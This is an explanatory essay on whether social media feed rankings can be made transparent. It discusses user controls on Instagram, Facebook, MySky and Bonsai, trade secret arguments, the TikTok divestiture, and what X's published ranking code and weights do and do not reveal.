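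The 20 people are not typical users, because the researchers excluded four who showed no gap between clicks and coins. The test for a gap was also easy to meet. Someone only had to engage with a low-quality post and give that category one coin or none, and ten coins spread evenly over eight posts come to barely more than one each. The study is better evidence of how people think about the conflict than of how common it is.

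In interviews, 20 participants each designed a feed for one of three invented people, choosing from 15 posts. Their rankings were less similar to a feed sorted by total engagement than random orderings were. When they explained their choices, 11 mentioned accuracy or trustworthy sources and only five mentioned entertainment. Four participants built something close to an engagement-ranked feed, two of them on purpose. One reasoned that a company's goal is to keep people on the site as long as possible.

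People tend to make more high-minded choices when they design a feed for someone else. A participant who ranked fact-checks first for a fictional 18-year-old might not want to read them in their own feed.

Kim and colleagues then asked what it would take to build such feeds. Most suggestions were for controls: a way to state preferences at the start, a slider for variety, a choice of algorithms, an option to sort by reliability. One participant pointed out that existing tools are hard to use because apps bury them in the settings. Participants also wanted a clearer idea of how content reaches them, but that was one of five themes. The question may have skewed the answers toward controls, since asking people how to build a feed prompts them to propose features.

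The participants who were happiest with their feeds tended to believe they were in charge of them. "I and I alone curate my own feed and content," one wrote. Yet the survey had just shown that this person, like everyone else in the final sample, engaged with a kind of content they said they barely wanted. People can evidently feel in control of their feeds without having much control. A platform could therefore satisfy users with settings that do very little, and users would struggle to notice without some explanation.

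### Requests in plain words

Instagram's "Your Algorithm" is the most prominent of the new controls. Instagram opened it to all US Reels users in December 2025, after a test that began in October. RTTNews' *Instagram Rolls Out New "Your Algorithm" Controls For U.S. Reels Users* (2025) describes a panel in which people can add or remove interests and watch sample videos for each. Instagram brought the tool to its main feed and Explore page in June 2026, according to Сизов's Ukrainian report *Facebook надає користувачам більше контролю над своїм алгоритмом* (2026).

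Facebook's version followed in October 2026 and takes plain-language requests through a chatbot prompt. Hutchinson (2026) reports in *Facebook adds plain language algorithm controls* that it covers both the main feed and Reels. Facebook promises that recommendations will respond at once. After someone taps "Interested" or "Not interested", the app may also ask what they liked or disliked. This helps because someone who rejects the post about cyclists may be tired of cycling, of that author or of angry strangers, and a single tap doesn't show which. Bell (2026) writes in *Don't like your Facebook feed?* that Meta wants to know, "within reason", what people would rather see.

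Instagram's sample videos give some idea of what the company means by each inferred interest, but the panel doesn't show how much weight each interest gets relative to everything else the platform predicts.

In the earlier example, the stranger's post scored 0.39 and the neighbour's 0.30. Suppose the user types "fewer arguments about traffic" and Facebook subtracts 0.05 from the scores of such posts. The stranger's post falls to 0.34 and still ranks first, so she sees no change. If Facebook subtracted 0.10 instead, the post would fall to 0.29 and rank below the neighbour's. In both cases, Facebook could truthfully report that it had taken her request into account.

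When someone adds an interest, Meta's system gives that topic extra weight for a limited period, Hutchinson reports from Meta's engineering blog. This makes sense for a new interest, since the models have no clicks to learn from yet. But a user who asks for woodworking and later sees it fade can't tell from her feed whether the boost expired or the system ranked the topic lower because she skipped some of the videos. The second possibility matters more to her, since she may have made the request because she was unhappy with recommendations based on her habits.

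### Sliders that show the formula

MySky is a Bluesky feed with a panel of sliders. Its code comes from an open-source research project at UC Berkeley and Georgetown, according to *GreenEarth is now MySky* (Stray, 2026). By late August 2026, more than 60,000 people a day were opening the feed, but many of them may never have used the sliders.

The panel lists its settings in the order the software applies them. In DiResta and Kramer's example, 30% of the candidate posts come from accounts the user follows, 20% from posts those accounts liked, 25% from authors and topics the user has liked before, and 25% from posts popular across the network. Raising one share lowers the others, so the user has to decide what she is willing to see less of. Sliders below these shares set how much "engaging" and "constructive" posts count, both at 0.50, and another slider covers politics. The panel ends with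 penalties for repeating an author or a topic.

MySky's sliders also show users in general terms how the feed ranks posts. Suppose MySky added the two weighted scores, and a stranger's post scored 0.8 for engaging and 0.2 for constructive, while a neighbour's scored 0.5 and 0.6. With both sliders at 0.50, the neighbour's post would lead by 0.55 to 0.50. If the user moved "engaging" to 0.8 and "constructive" to 0.2, the stranger's post would lead by 0.68 to 0.52. She would learn what the feed trades off by watching the order change, without reading a system card.

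*MySky*, an article on the website of AT Protocol, the technology Bluesky runs on, promises a view of "the whole ranking pipeline exactly as it runs." The sliders show the stages and the ranking weights, but they don't by themselves show why the software rated the neighbour's post 0.6 for constructiveness, and that rating affects the result as much as the slider setting does. The rating is also a matter of judgement. Tech and Social Cohesion's *Now You Can Choose a Constructive Feed* (2026) explains that an angry post can count as constructive if it helps people relate across a difference rather than merely provoking more reactions. Reasonable people would disagree about whether the cyclist post does. A user who turns this slider up is trusting the developers' idea of a good argument, although anyone with the skill can read the open code to see how they apply it.

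MySky can be this open partly because of its size and purpose. It has no advertisers and doesn't need to keep anyone scrolling, and its users chose it because they wanted a feed they could adjust.

### What people ask once they have control

People who built their own feeds in the field study of *Bonsai* kept asking why posts appeared, which suggests that control doesn't replace explanation. The study is the closest thing to a test of this question.

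The 15 participants, all but one of them academics, used the system for a median of 11 days in the summer of 2025. They described the feed they wanted in ordinary language. One asked for research on quantum computing and European politics, and another for a feed of followed accounts "without any US mention". A language model turned each description into a list of sources and a set of topics to include or limit, which the participants could edit. They then chose whether relevance, recency or popularity should count most.

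Participants had written their feed's instructions themselves and could usually see which ones a post matched, but several could not tell how it had got into the feed. One person didn't know where the posts came from, and another wanted the system to state the reason "instead of me trying to guess". A third asked how many posts each step had removed, to learn what the feed was leaving out. These are requests for explanations of individual posts and for a record of filtering.

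They had a practical reason to ask. One participant couldn't see what a search contributed to the feed, and so was unsure whether to delete it or boost it. The feeds also contained mistakes. When annotators checked a sample of posts against the users' instructions, they judged 70% relevant, 16% not relevant, and 7% to be posts that the system should have excluded. A user who sees a post that should have been excluded needs to know whether the instruction was badly worded or the model failed to follow it, because the user can fix only the wording.

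Other participants wanted transparency so they could trust the system. One would have liked everything to be open source, as proof that nobody was manipulating the instructions. Another had doubts because the study hadn't told participants which model it used. Control had created this worry. Users of an ordinary feed like TikTok's don't write instructions, so they have no reason to wonder whether the system is following them.

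Users can't control every part of a feed. Participants using Bonsai could decide how much popularity mattered, but its designers chose how to measure it, counting a repost as three likes and a reply as two.

The sample limits how far these findings generalize. Academics are used to asking how things work, and some of these participants were language model researchers. Most Facebook users would probably ask fewer questions. Even in this group, effort mattered. Four participants worked hard on their feeds and thought it worthwhile, five made a few edits and stopped, and six found their first feed inadequate and either gave up on it or built another. One participant said, "I'm very lazy and I want to be more in control," and added that they wanted to stay lazy.

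Occasional survey questions give users some influence over the ranking without requiring them to manage it. The Knight-Georgetown Institute points to Pinterest, which asks users about qualities such as inspiration and relevance and uses the answers to evaluate new models before launch. However, users can't see what effect their answers had.

### The explanation that a control needs

The evidence suggests that more users act on a wish for control than on a wish for explanation. Users mute, unfollow and tap "Not interested" in large numbers, and the young adults in the study by Kim and colleagues mostly proposed settings. For simple requests, a control needs no explanation because users can see whether it worked, for example by checking whether a muted account has gone from their feed.

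Control depends on explanation when a setting changes the odds of seeing something instead of switching it off. A request for "more woodworking" or "fewer arguments" is weighed against everything else in the formula, so a user can't judge from a handful of posts whether it worked. Two people who tried *Bonsai* disagreed about whether "not interested" made any difference on Twitter, though both may have been right about their own feeds.

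Such a user needs to know what will change if she moves the slider, which a "Why am I seeing this?" notice does not tell her. *Bonsai* recommends that feeds let people trace a post to the preference that brought it in and preview the effect of a new setting. Facebook could rank the current batch of posts twice, with and without the request for fewer arguments, and show her which ones moved. This would take much the same computation as a counterfactual explanation, and she would find out immediately if the request was too weak to matter.

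Controls can become what *Bonsai* calls "user agency theatre", features that give users an impression of influence while the default ranking stays in place. Defaults determine most of what most people see, and when critics complain about the defaults, a company can point to a control panel that few people use.

Nor could any viewer's setting tell the owner of the comedy page why her reach fell, or show whether a platform suppresses certain views.

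A platform that wants to satisfy users while disclosing little has good reason to offer controls first, because they are popular and a chat box reveals almost nothing about the ranking formula. Previews of how each setting changes the feed would reveal more. A patient user, or a competitor with many accounts, could move one slider at a time, note which posts changed places, and begin to estimate how much each factor counts.

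## The objection that ranking systems are trade secrets

A competitor who worked out a platform's ranking weights by moving sliders and watching how the posts move would probably not be stealing a trade secret. WIPO, the United Nations agency for intellectual property, lists independent discovery and the testing of a publicly available product among the lawful ways to obtain a secret in the EU. The platform's terms of use might still forbid any fake accounts used in the testing. Platforms object to having to hand over information that rivals would otherwise need to work out.

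### What counts as a trade secret

Under the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2016/943* (2016), information is a trade secret if it is not generally known or easily accessible to people who normally deal with that kind of information, it has commercial value because it is secret, and the company has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. Dubey (2026) explains in *Trade Secret Protection in the European Union* that before the directive, EU countries had no common definition and protected trade secrets very unevenly.

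American law is similar. The U.S. Code (2021) treats formulas, methods, programs and codes, among other things, as trade secrets if the owner takes reasonable measures to keep them secret and they have economic value because others do not know them. The Ninth Circuit's *Trade Secret—Defined*, a model jury instruction, specifies that these "others" are people who could profit from disclosing or using the information.

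Ranking weights, code and model parameters can all meet these conditions if the company guards them. A goal that Meta has published on its website does not qualify, because it is no longer secret. A combination of well-known parts can qualify, since the EU definition covers the "precise configuration and assembly" of components. One platform's full set of predictions and weights may therefore be a secret even though everyone knows that feeds count likes and replies.

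Neither definition depends on whether the public would benefit from knowing the information, so calling it a trade secret doesn't settle whether a platform should have to disclose it. Food companies must list their ingredients on the packet, which reveals something to competitors, but they can keep the recipe secret.

### The argument and its premises

TikTok (2024) petitioned a US appeals court to overturn a law forcing the sale of its American business. In the petition, it called its recommendation engine "proprietary" and "a key to the success of TikTok in the United States". It attributed much of the app's popularity to how well the engine works, and said the engine had created a style and community that "cannot be replicated on any other platform today".

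TikTok has also claimed trade secrecy directly. After Vermont sued it for allegedly breaking consumer protection law, TikTok asked the court in November 2024 to keep parts of the state's complaint sealed. The Vermont Superior Court's *Opinion and Order on TikTok's Motion to Seal* lists TikTok's reasons, which include people's safety and the protection of "confidential business information or trade secrets". That phrase also covers material that is not a trade secret, such as an internal memo about teenagers' screen time that would be of no use to competitors.

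As an argument against disclosure, the trade secret claim needs three premises:

1. The ranking gives the platform an advantage over its competitors.
2. Competitors could copy the ranking from what the platform disclosed.
3. The platform's loss would be greater than the benefit to the public.

If any of these is false for a particular item, the argument fails for that item, even if it succeeds for others.

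| What the platform would disclose | Advantage over competitors | Can competitors copy it? | Is the loss greater than the public benefit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal and success metrics | Small, since rivals pursue similar goals | Yes, but they gain little | No |
| Signals and predictions | Some | In part, since they need their own data and models | Usually not, and Meta already publishes many |
| Ranking weights | Some, while they are current | They can copy the numbers but not the results | Doubtful |
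| Code | Large | Much of it, with skilled engineers | Possibly |
| Model parameters | Large | Yes, if they also have the code and signals | Probably |
| Behavioural data on all users | Large | Yes | Yes, and users would lose their privacy |
| One user's own data, shown only to her | Very small | Hardly | No |
| Reason for one post, in words | Very small | Hardly, even from thousands of notices | No |
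| Measured effects of the ranking | Some | They can learn from the findings | Usually not |

Ranking weights are a short list of numbers, but copying them would not reproduce a platform's feed, because each weight multiplies a prediction from the platform's own model. In the earlier example, the neighbour's post had a 0.03 chance of a reply, which contributed 0.30 to its score at a weight of 10. Suppose a rival copies that weight, but its model overestimates replies and puts the chance at 0.06. Replies would then contribute 0.60, twice as much as on the original platform. The rival would have to tune the weights again for its own models and users. The published weights might give it a better starting point and save it some experiments, but they would become less useful each time the original platform changed them.

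Model parameters are a better example of a valuable secret. A platform learns them from an enormous record of what people watched, skipped and replied to, which a new competitor lacks. Someone who obtained the parameters and the code would get much of the benefit of that record without first attracting the users. But the parameters that represent particular people and posts would be of little use on a platform with different ones.

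Trade secrecy is a poor reason to refuse users a plain explanation of why one post ranked where it did, because the explanation can leave out the numbers that would reveal a weight. If a platform told a user that a post had a 0.05 chance of a reply and that replies added 0.50 to its score, anyone could divide 0.50 by 0.05 and find that the weight on replies is 10. The platform could instead write, "We put this first mainly because we expect you to reply." A competitor that collected a million of these notices could learn that replies matter a great deal, but it would not know the probabilities needed to calculate the weight.

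Meta and LinkedIn also weaken the trade secret argument by publishing technical papers that engineers at rival firms can read. If they can tell competitors this much, they can tell users the same things in everyday language. They can fairly answer that they choose what goes into a paper and leave out the most valuable numbers, and that a law might not give them that choice. X, however, judged that it could publish its ranking code and stay in business.

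### TikTok's algorithm and the forced sale

The struggle over TikTok's US business is the best evidence that a ranking system can be very valuable. In August 2020 President Trump ordered ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese owner, to sell the business. Two weeks later China added "personalized recommendation technology based on data analysis" to its list of restricted exports, according to a translation in CSET's *Revisions to the Content of the Catalog* (2020). The list did not name TikTok, but China's state news agency quoted a professor who thought the new entry might apply to it. If it did, ByteDance would need a government licence to sell the algorithm abroad.

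In 2024 Congress passed a law that would ban TikTok unless ByteDance sold the US business. The law also ruled out any continuing "operational relationship" between the two, including cooperation on running a recommendation algorithm. On its face, this meant the buyers would have to own the algorithm outright or build another.

Bloomberg Government's *TikTok's Algorithm to Be Secured by Oracle Under Trump Deal* (2025) reported that, by September 2025, the plan was for TikTok's American owners to lease a copy of the algorithm from ByteDance and retrain it. The deal closed in January 2026 on much the same terms. Axios' *TikTok divestiture deal closes* (2026) reports that a new joint venture licenses the algorithm from ByteDance and will retrain it on data from US users. The software company Oracle and the investment firms Silver Lake and MGX each own 15% of the venture, and ByteDance owns 19.9%.

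The venture announced in Silver Lake's *TikTok USDS Joint Venture LLC Established in Compliance with U.S. Regulatory Requirements* that it will keep the algorithm in Oracle's American data centres and review the source code continually with Oracle's help. The announcement doesn't mention the licence. Fortune (2026) observed that the outcome looked a lot like a plan ByteDance had proposed years earlier.

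There is a dispute over whether this counts as a sale under the 2024 law. Ballou's *Tan v. Trump Motion to Amend* (2026), filed for two investors in rival companies and a former ByteDance employee, argues that the licence is the kind of cooperation that Congress prohibited. The Justice Department's *Application of the No TikTok on Government Devices Act* (2026) concludes that the venture is independent and is revising the app's "most critical software component". The department relied on a letter from the venture's general counsel for the facts.

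The price is weak evidence of what the algorithm is worth. The deal valued the US business at about $14 billion, which Axios calls extremely low because analysts estimate that the business earns that much from advertising every year. The missing algorithm could explain the discount, but so could the fact that ByteDance had to sell or face a ban, and that it kept the US advertising and e-commerce operations. The challengers also allege that the president turned down an offer $6 billion higher because the other bidders had not enriched him.

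The buyers chose to license ByteDance's software, even though this exposed the deal to a legal challenge that a newly written algorithm might have avoided. They could also have trained a new system on the American user data that the venture would hold. Their choice suggests that ByteDance's code and design were valuable in themselves, but the buyers may mainly have wanted to keep the app running without interruption.

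TikTok's own petition casts doubt on how easily a rival could copy such a system. It told the court that new engineers, even with all the source code, would need years to learn the platform well enough to maintain it. TikTok had a motive to exaggerate, because it was arguing that a sale was impossible. Its claim also covered the whole platform, much of which has nothing to do with recommendations, and a rival could borrow one good idea without learning to maintain everything. Still, a company that takes this position can't also claim that a page of plain description would let competitors reproduce its feed.

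The dispute was over a complete working system, so it supports keeping code and parameters secret, but it does not show that ByteDance would lose anything by telling a user why she got a particular video. TikTok was already giving such reasons in its "Why this video" panel. The audit by Mousavi and colleagues found that some of them were false, and correcting those would not help a competitor.

### Secrets that are merely embarrassing

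In *The Black Box Society* (2015), the best-known case against this kind of corporate secrecy, the legal scholar Frank Pasquale argues that companies observe people in ever greater detail while using the law to keep their own practices secret. Confidentiality rules that stop rivals from copying an algorithm also stop customers, journalists and regulators from finding out whether it treats people fairly.

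Suppose a platform has a rule that pushes down posts linking to a competitor's app. The rule may be commercially valuable and carefully guarded, so it could qualify as a trade secret. It could also be an abuse of the platform's power, but nobody outside the company could establish that without seeing the rule or measuring its effects. The company could make the same claim of secrecy against a regulator as against a thief.

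Details of Facebook's ranking system became public in 2021, when Frances Haugen, a former product manager, gave thousands of pages of internal research and discussion to the press and US authorities. *The Washington Post* reported from these documents that Facebook began counting each emoji reaction, including the angry face, as five likes in 2017. In 2019 the company's data scientists confirmed that posts with many angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation, toxicity or low-quality news. Facebook cut the weight of the angry reaction to zero in 2020.

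By the time of the leak, the weight of five was useless to a competitor because Facebook had abandoned it. The finding about anger was more useful because a rival that read it could avoid repeating Facebook's mistake, and trade secret law can protect knowledge of what doesn't work. But if other platforms stop rewarding anger because they have read Facebook's research, the public gains. The third premise, that the platform's loss outweighs the public benefit, is therefore hard to defend here.

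Information that is merely embarrassing does not fit the American definition of a trade secret well, because a trade secret's value must come from keeping it from people who could profit by it. It is easier to argue that such information qualifies under the EU directive. One of the directive's recitals, the introductory passages that explain a law's purpose, treats information as commercially valuable if disclosing it would probably harm the holder's business or financial interests, and a scandal can cause such harm. However, the directive protects people who reveal misconduct to serve the public interest, so a whistleblower in Haugen's position would have a defence.

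The leaked documents show that the same claim of confidentiality can cover both embarrassing material and commercially sensitive material, and that outsiders can't tell from the claim which kind is being withheld. They don't prove that embarrassment is Facebook's usual reason for secrecy. Haugen chose documents that supported her concerns, and a company's files also contain product plans and test results that would be valuable to rivals.

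### The effect on investment

Platforms can have a respectable reason to keep their ranking systems secret even when they have no misconduct to hide. If rivals can use the results of an experiment for free, a company has less incentive to fund the next one. In the recitals to its trade secrets directive, the European Union notes that businesses value trade secrets as much as patents and use confidentiality to manage both competitiveness and research.

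Suppose a platform spends $10 million on experiments to find a better set of ranking weights. The new weights bring in an extra $12 million over the following year, after which the platform replaces them. It makes $2 million on the project. If it had to publish the weights immediately and rivals copied them, halving the gain to $6 million, it would lose $4 million and would have no financial reason to start the project.

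This is a good argument against publishing everything immediately, but a weaker one against publishing after a delay. If the platform in the example could wait a year, it would keep the full $12 million, and researchers could still study the old weights' effects. If rivals could not make the copied weights work with their own models, even immediate publication would cost the platform much less than half its gain.

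The argument also assumes that the lost research would have benefited somebody besides the company. Better spam detection benefits users, but an experiment that finds a way to keep people scrolling for another ten minutes may not, and society would lose little if platforms ran fewer of those. Since the same team may do both kinds of work, a disclosure rule could discourage both.

### Showing the system to an auditor

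A platform can disclose its ranking system in confidence to someone who is not a competitor. It might let a regulator's engineers read the code on a secure computer, or let an outside auditor run tests on its data and publish only the conclusions. Pasquale favours this kind of arrangement, which he calls "qualified transparency", and the EU's DSA takes trade secrets into account when it gives outsiders access to platforms' data.

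Showing the information only to people who have a duty to protect it answers most of the trade secret objection, because the information then stays secret in the legal sense. TikTok has accepted the principle. Between January 2021 and August 2022, it negotiated a draft security agreement of about 90 pages with the US government, under which Oracle would have vetted its source code. In the Vermont case, the state obtained material from TikTok through investigative demands and based a lawsuit on it, while the public received a redacted complaint. Platforms can still worry about leaks, or about an auditor who later goes to work for a rival, but they already run these risks with their own staff.

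Confidential review also has problems, as TikTok's case shows. Senator Edward Markey, in a letter to the new venture (Markey (2026)), cites a Justice Department official's 2024 declaration that TikTok's algorithms contained about two billion lines of code. Oracle estimated that a review would take three years. In its petition, TikTok had mentioned only "millions of lines" for the whole platform. The government was then arguing that code review could not solve the problem, so it had reason to prefer the larger figure. With either figure, the company would change the code before anyone could finish reading it.

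Reading the code may not reveal much anyway. The same official doubted that reviewers could tell a feature with an ordinary commercial purpose from one meant to manipulate users. In a second letter, to Oracle, Markey suggested that malicious code could be hidden in an urgent security update. Auditors would often learn more by testing what the system does. For example, they could give it the same batch of posts twice, changing only the political slant of some, and compare the results.

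The auditor also has to be independent. Oracle reviews the source code of a venture in which it owns 15%, and it would lose money if it found something that frightened users away. The arrangements for supervising the algorithm can also be secret. Four months after the sale, Markey was still asking for a copy of the licence and an explanation of what "retraining" meant. People outside the venture could not tell which parts of the algorithm ByteDance still controlled.

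Even a perfect audit wouldn't help the user with the cyclist post, who wants to know why a stranger's complaint came before her neighbour's news. An auditor might certify that the platform doesn't favour one party or suppress a group's posts, which would be useful to people who suspect it of doing so. But the certificate would describe millions of feeds and wouldn't explain the order of posts in hers.

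An auditor with access to the saved scores could help her indirectly by drawing a random sample of 1,000 "Why am I seeing this?" notices and counting how many named the factor that decided the order. The platform could publish that count without revealing any ranking weights, and users would have some reason to believe the notices. This would help her only if the platform wrote notices more specific than "You liked similar posts."

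## What X published and what it withheld

X has published its ranking code for anyone to read, including competitors, instead of showing it to an auditor in confidence. That makes X the best available test of whether publishing code makes a feed transparent. When the platform, then still Twitter, made its first release on 31 March 2023, Elon Musk wrote that the "acid test" was whether independent third parties could determine "with reasonable accuracy, what will probably be shown to users", in a post reproduced in Gorilla Sun's *Everything we learned about the Twitter algorithm so far*. After three more releases, outsiders know a good deal about the feed's rules, but they still can't make that prediction.

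### The four releases

The 2023 code belonged to an older ranking system. According to Twitter, the system gathered about 1,500 candidate posts for each request and scored them with a neural network of about 48 million parameters, which predicted ten kinds of engagement. The company said its goal was "full transparency", but it left out its advertising code, training data and model parameters. According to the statement quoted on the technology site Slashdot, it also withheld any code that it thought would compromise users' safety and privacy or weaken its defences against bad actors, including its work against child sexual exploitation.

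CSMaP, a research centre on social media and politics at New York University, was unimpressed by the release. Its *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm?* noted that key parameters, lists of features and the data were missing. Its *Twitter's Transparency Theater* added that Musk had meanwhile shut down the research API, through which academics collected posts. This cut outsiders off from much of the data they needed to study what the published part of the code did.

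Musk promised that within weeks Twitter would open "literally everything that contributes to showing a tweet", as quoted in DW's *Twitter reveals code showing why tweets pop-up*, but the company did not do so. The Knight First Amendment Institute recorded one early change to the file of ranking weights, and the introduction to the repository, the online folder that holds the code, later carried the company's new name, X. Social Media Today's report that the company never updated the code is therefore slightly overstated.

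On 10 January 2026 Musk made a new promise, quoted by PPC Land, that within seven days X would publish all the code that recommends ordinary posts and ads. X would then repeat this every four weeks, with notes on what had changed. X published the code ten days after the promise. A four-week schedule would have produced seven updates by mid-August, but X made two major ones.

| Release | What X added | What it left out |
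|---|---|---|
| 31 March 2023 | Much of the code for the older ranking, with the ranking weights in a separate file | Model parameters, data, advertising code, some safety code |
| 20 January 2026 | Code for a new ranker based on the design of Grok, the language model made by Musk's company xAI | Ranking weights, production parameters, data |
| 15 May 2026 | A version that outsiders can run, with a small demonstration model and code for classifying posts and placing ads | Ranking weights, production parameters, data |
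| 13 August 2026 | Ranking weights, code for visibility filtering, and a test of a tool that shows users the labels on their posts | Production parameters, data, some rules and thresholds |

The new design makes the released code less informative than before. Engineers gave the 2023 ranker thousands of features, including an estimate of how likely two users were to interact. X (2026) writes in its introduction to the May release that it has "eliminated every single hand-engineered feature". The model now learns to predict what a user is likely to do next from a record of what they liked, replied to and shared. The model's parameters, which X keeps private, therefore determine more of the user's feed.

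The demonstration model lets a programmer watch the steps run in order and learn how the parts fit together. It has only two layers and is a download of about 3 GB. There is no reason to expect it to order posts the way X's production model does.

### Reading the August code

*X published the real rules of reach* (2026), a commentator's guide, explains that of the last two releases, the May version showed how the system was built and the August version showed its settings. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* is the most detailed independent reading, and its figures agree with others where they overlap. Social Media Today gives the same weight for a report, and Li and Gao (2026), in *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?*, give the same weight for a reply. The 2023 figures below appear in Amnesty International's *UK* (2025), a technical analysis of X's role in riots in Britain.

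| Predicted action | Ranking weight, 2023 | Ranking weight, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Reply | 13.5 | 5 |
| Copying the link | None listed | 20 |
| "Not interested" | −74, shared with mutes and blocks | −43 |
| Mute | −74, as above | −59 |
| Block | −74, as above | −31 |
| Report | −369 | −234 |

The table can't establish that X now values replies less than half as much as it did, because X also replaced the model that makes the predictions. If the new model gives higher reply probabilities than the old one did, a smaller weight could have the same effect. The table also doesn't show when the weight changed, because X published no new values in between.

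The weights multiply the predicted chance that a viewer will take an action, not the number of times people have already taken it. If the model predicts a 1 in 10,000 chance that a viewer will report a post, the post's score drops by 0.0234, which a 4.7% chance of a like would offset. Rare actions need large weights to have any influence. Many people instead compared the weights for a report (-234) and a like (0.5) and concluded that one report cancels out 468 likes. X has since added a long comment to the code explaining this.

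The rules that X applies after the weighted sum shape much of the feed. A second post by the same author keeps 62.5% of its score, a third keeps 43.75%, and later posts keep less, down to a minimum of 25%. Posts from accounts the viewer doesn't follow keep 75%, as do replies and reposts by accounts she does follow. X can lift one post by an author with fewer than 1,000 followers to around fifteenth place. No user could have worked out these rules from experience, and a platform could explain most of them in everyday language on a single page.

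The code also shows how shadowbanning, a hidden limit on someone's reach, can affect some viewers and not others. X has two sets of visibility rules. The stricter set applies to posts by accounts the viewer doesn't follow, and includes 26 checks that X skips for followers. A broad spam filter may therefore hide a post from strangers but not from followers, so an author can't rule out a filter by asking her followers whether they can see her posts.

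### Why the order of two posts stays unexplained

This calculation applies X's weights to the earlier example, in which a stranger complained about cyclists and a neighbour asked about a road closure. It uses the same probabilities as before and includes only three of the roughly sixty predictions that X now makes.

| | Stranger's post | Neighbour's post |
|---|---|---|
| Like (0.5) | 0.020 | 0.025 |
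| Reply (5) | 0.250 | 0.150 |
| "Not interested" (−43) | −0.129 | −0.043 |
| Weighted sum | 0.141 | 0.132 |
| After the 25% cut for accounts not followed | **0.106** | **0.132** |

The stranger's post has the higher weighted sum but ranks below the neighbour's after the cut. "You see this first because you follow your neighbour" would therefore be a faithful explanation here, though it was not under the formula in the first example. If the neighbour also follows the user back, X adds 15 to the reply weight for her original posts, and her score rises to 0.582.

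A real user can't fill in this table because X doesn't show her the probabilities. She could use the August release to work out how X would choose between the two posts only if she already knew what X expected her to do.

Keith Coleman, a vice-president of product at X, suggested that users give the source code and their account data to a language model and ask what affects the visibility of their posts, Social Media Today reports. That may work for a question about a rule, such as whether reposts lose a quarter of their score. If asked about the order of two posts, the language model would give only a plausible guess, because it, like the user, would not have the probabilities used to rank them.

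### What is still missing

*What's missing* (2026), an unofficial guide to the repository, has the fullest list of omissions, though its entries are better treated as leads than as findings. According to the guide, X left out the trained parameters of its production model, the indexes it searches for candidate posts, the auction that selects ads, and the code that assembles a user's history of actions. The guide also lists as missing some rule files and the prompts for Grox, X's system for classifying posts. Several cut-off points in the safety rules are set to 9.99, apparently as a placeholder. X's own introduction to the May release supports the claim about the trained parameters, since it describes the included model as a "mini" version.

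Some of these omissions matter more than others, and some are easier to justify. To pass Musk's acid test, an outsider would need the production parameters and real users' histories, but the histories are also what X has the best reason to keep private. Blanking out a spam threshold is easy to defend, because a spammer who knew it could stay just below it. Withholding the code that builds the histories is harder to justify. Publishing it would show users which of their actions the model takes into account and how far back it looks, without revealing anyone's data.

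### The label tool

For people who post, the most useful part of the August release may be a tool X is testing that lists any labels limiting a person's reach. The list is a download covering the past month, available to a random group of accounts at least a year old. *X publishes more of its ranking code and tests a tool* (2026), by the marketing agency Relevant Audience, points out that people can see from the labels what the system did to a post, rather than only what the ranking code allows it to do.

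This nearly answers a question that creators ask on every platform. If the owner of the comedy page finds a label on a joke that did badly, she can look up the rule that uses it and see whether it hides the joke from everyone or only from strangers. If the list is complete and empty, that suggests the cause was the ranking or the joke itself. Where X has removed a cut-off from the published rules, she can't tell whether the post was just over the line or far past it. She also can't look up the labels behind a drop in reach that began in the spring, because the list covers only one month.

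### What outsiders concluded about replies

In the weights X published, a reply counts far more than a like. Whether this improves or worsens the feed depends on what people reply to, which the code doesn't show. Three groups of researchers have reached quite different conclusions about the effect.

On 29 July 2024, a 17-year-old murdered three girls in Southport, in the north of England. False claims that he was a Muslim asylum seeker spread on X and elsewhere before riots broke out in several towns. After the riots, Amnesty International examined the code X had published in 2023 and argued that the weight on replies pushes posts that start arguments to the top, whether or not they are true. It also found that X multiplied the scores of paying subscribers' posts by roughly four when showing them to followers and by two when showing them to others.

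The organisation also collected 292 posts and reposts from far-right activist Tommy Robinson's account between 3 and 8 August. He had about 900,000 followers, but 15% of the posts and reposts passed a million views. His posts received over 580 million views in the two weeks after the murders.

Amnesty's case links the code to the riots only weakly. The code it analysed was 16 months old when the riots began, and X did not reply when asked whether it had changed anything since. High view counts are consistent with algorithmic promotion, but Amnesty acknowledges that they could also reflect the huge numbers of people looking for news that week and resharing what they found. Amnesty found no evidence that the ranking model checked whether a post was harmful before promoting it, but this finding is limited because Twitter had withheld much of its safety code.

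Amnesty also misreads the formula when it argues that a like or reply from Musk, who has the most followers on the platform, triggers a high-weight signal in the ranking. The weights apply to what the viewer is likely to do, so Musk's reply doesn't add 13.5 to a post's score. His activity could still spread a post, because Twitter looked for candidate posts among those that a user's followed accounts had engaged with.

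Li and Gao used the same weights but came to almost the opposite view of replies. They class a reply as a thoughtful response and a like or repost as an instant reaction. In their collection of posts about the 2024 US election, replies made up 33.0% of engagement with posts linking to low-credibility sites and 46.4% with posts linking to high-credibility ones, when total engagement was equal, so a high weight on replies should favour the more reliable sources. But they argue that the formula lets many expected likes and reposts make up for a lack of expected replies.

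Researchers had no records from X's live system, so they wrote their own version of the 2023 ranking and ran it as a simulation to test how its weights affected the spread of low-credibility posts. Changing the weights did little to reduce the exposure of these posts relative to others, and sometimes increased it. Holding a post back until its predicted replies and quotes were high enough worked better. These results come from a simulation and concern links to unreliable sites. Many of the Southport claims were simply assertions by well-known accounts, so Amnesty could be right about those.

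*Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026), the third study, looked at the feeds themselves. It reports the full results of the survey of 715 American X users that Stanford HAI described. In September and October 2024, participants installed a browser extension that recorded both their "For You" feed and the posts available from accounts they followed. A language model rated how strongly the posts expressed each of 19 basic values, such as tradition, caring and tolerance.

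The researchers compared these ratings with each person's own values by a rank correlation, which runs from −1 (exactly reversed) to 1 (identical order).

| Compared with the user's own values | All | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posts from followed accounts | 0.30 | No difference between the parties | No difference between the parties |
| What the ranking amplified | −0.15 | −0.23 | −0.04 |
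| Posts the user liked | Not given | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Posts the user replied to | Not given | −0.07 | 0.06 |

People followed accounts that broadly shared their values, but the ranking slightly favored posts that went against those values. A replication found the same for Democrats (−0.20) but a very small positive match for Republicans (0.04). Participants in both parties thought the feed matched their values better than it did.

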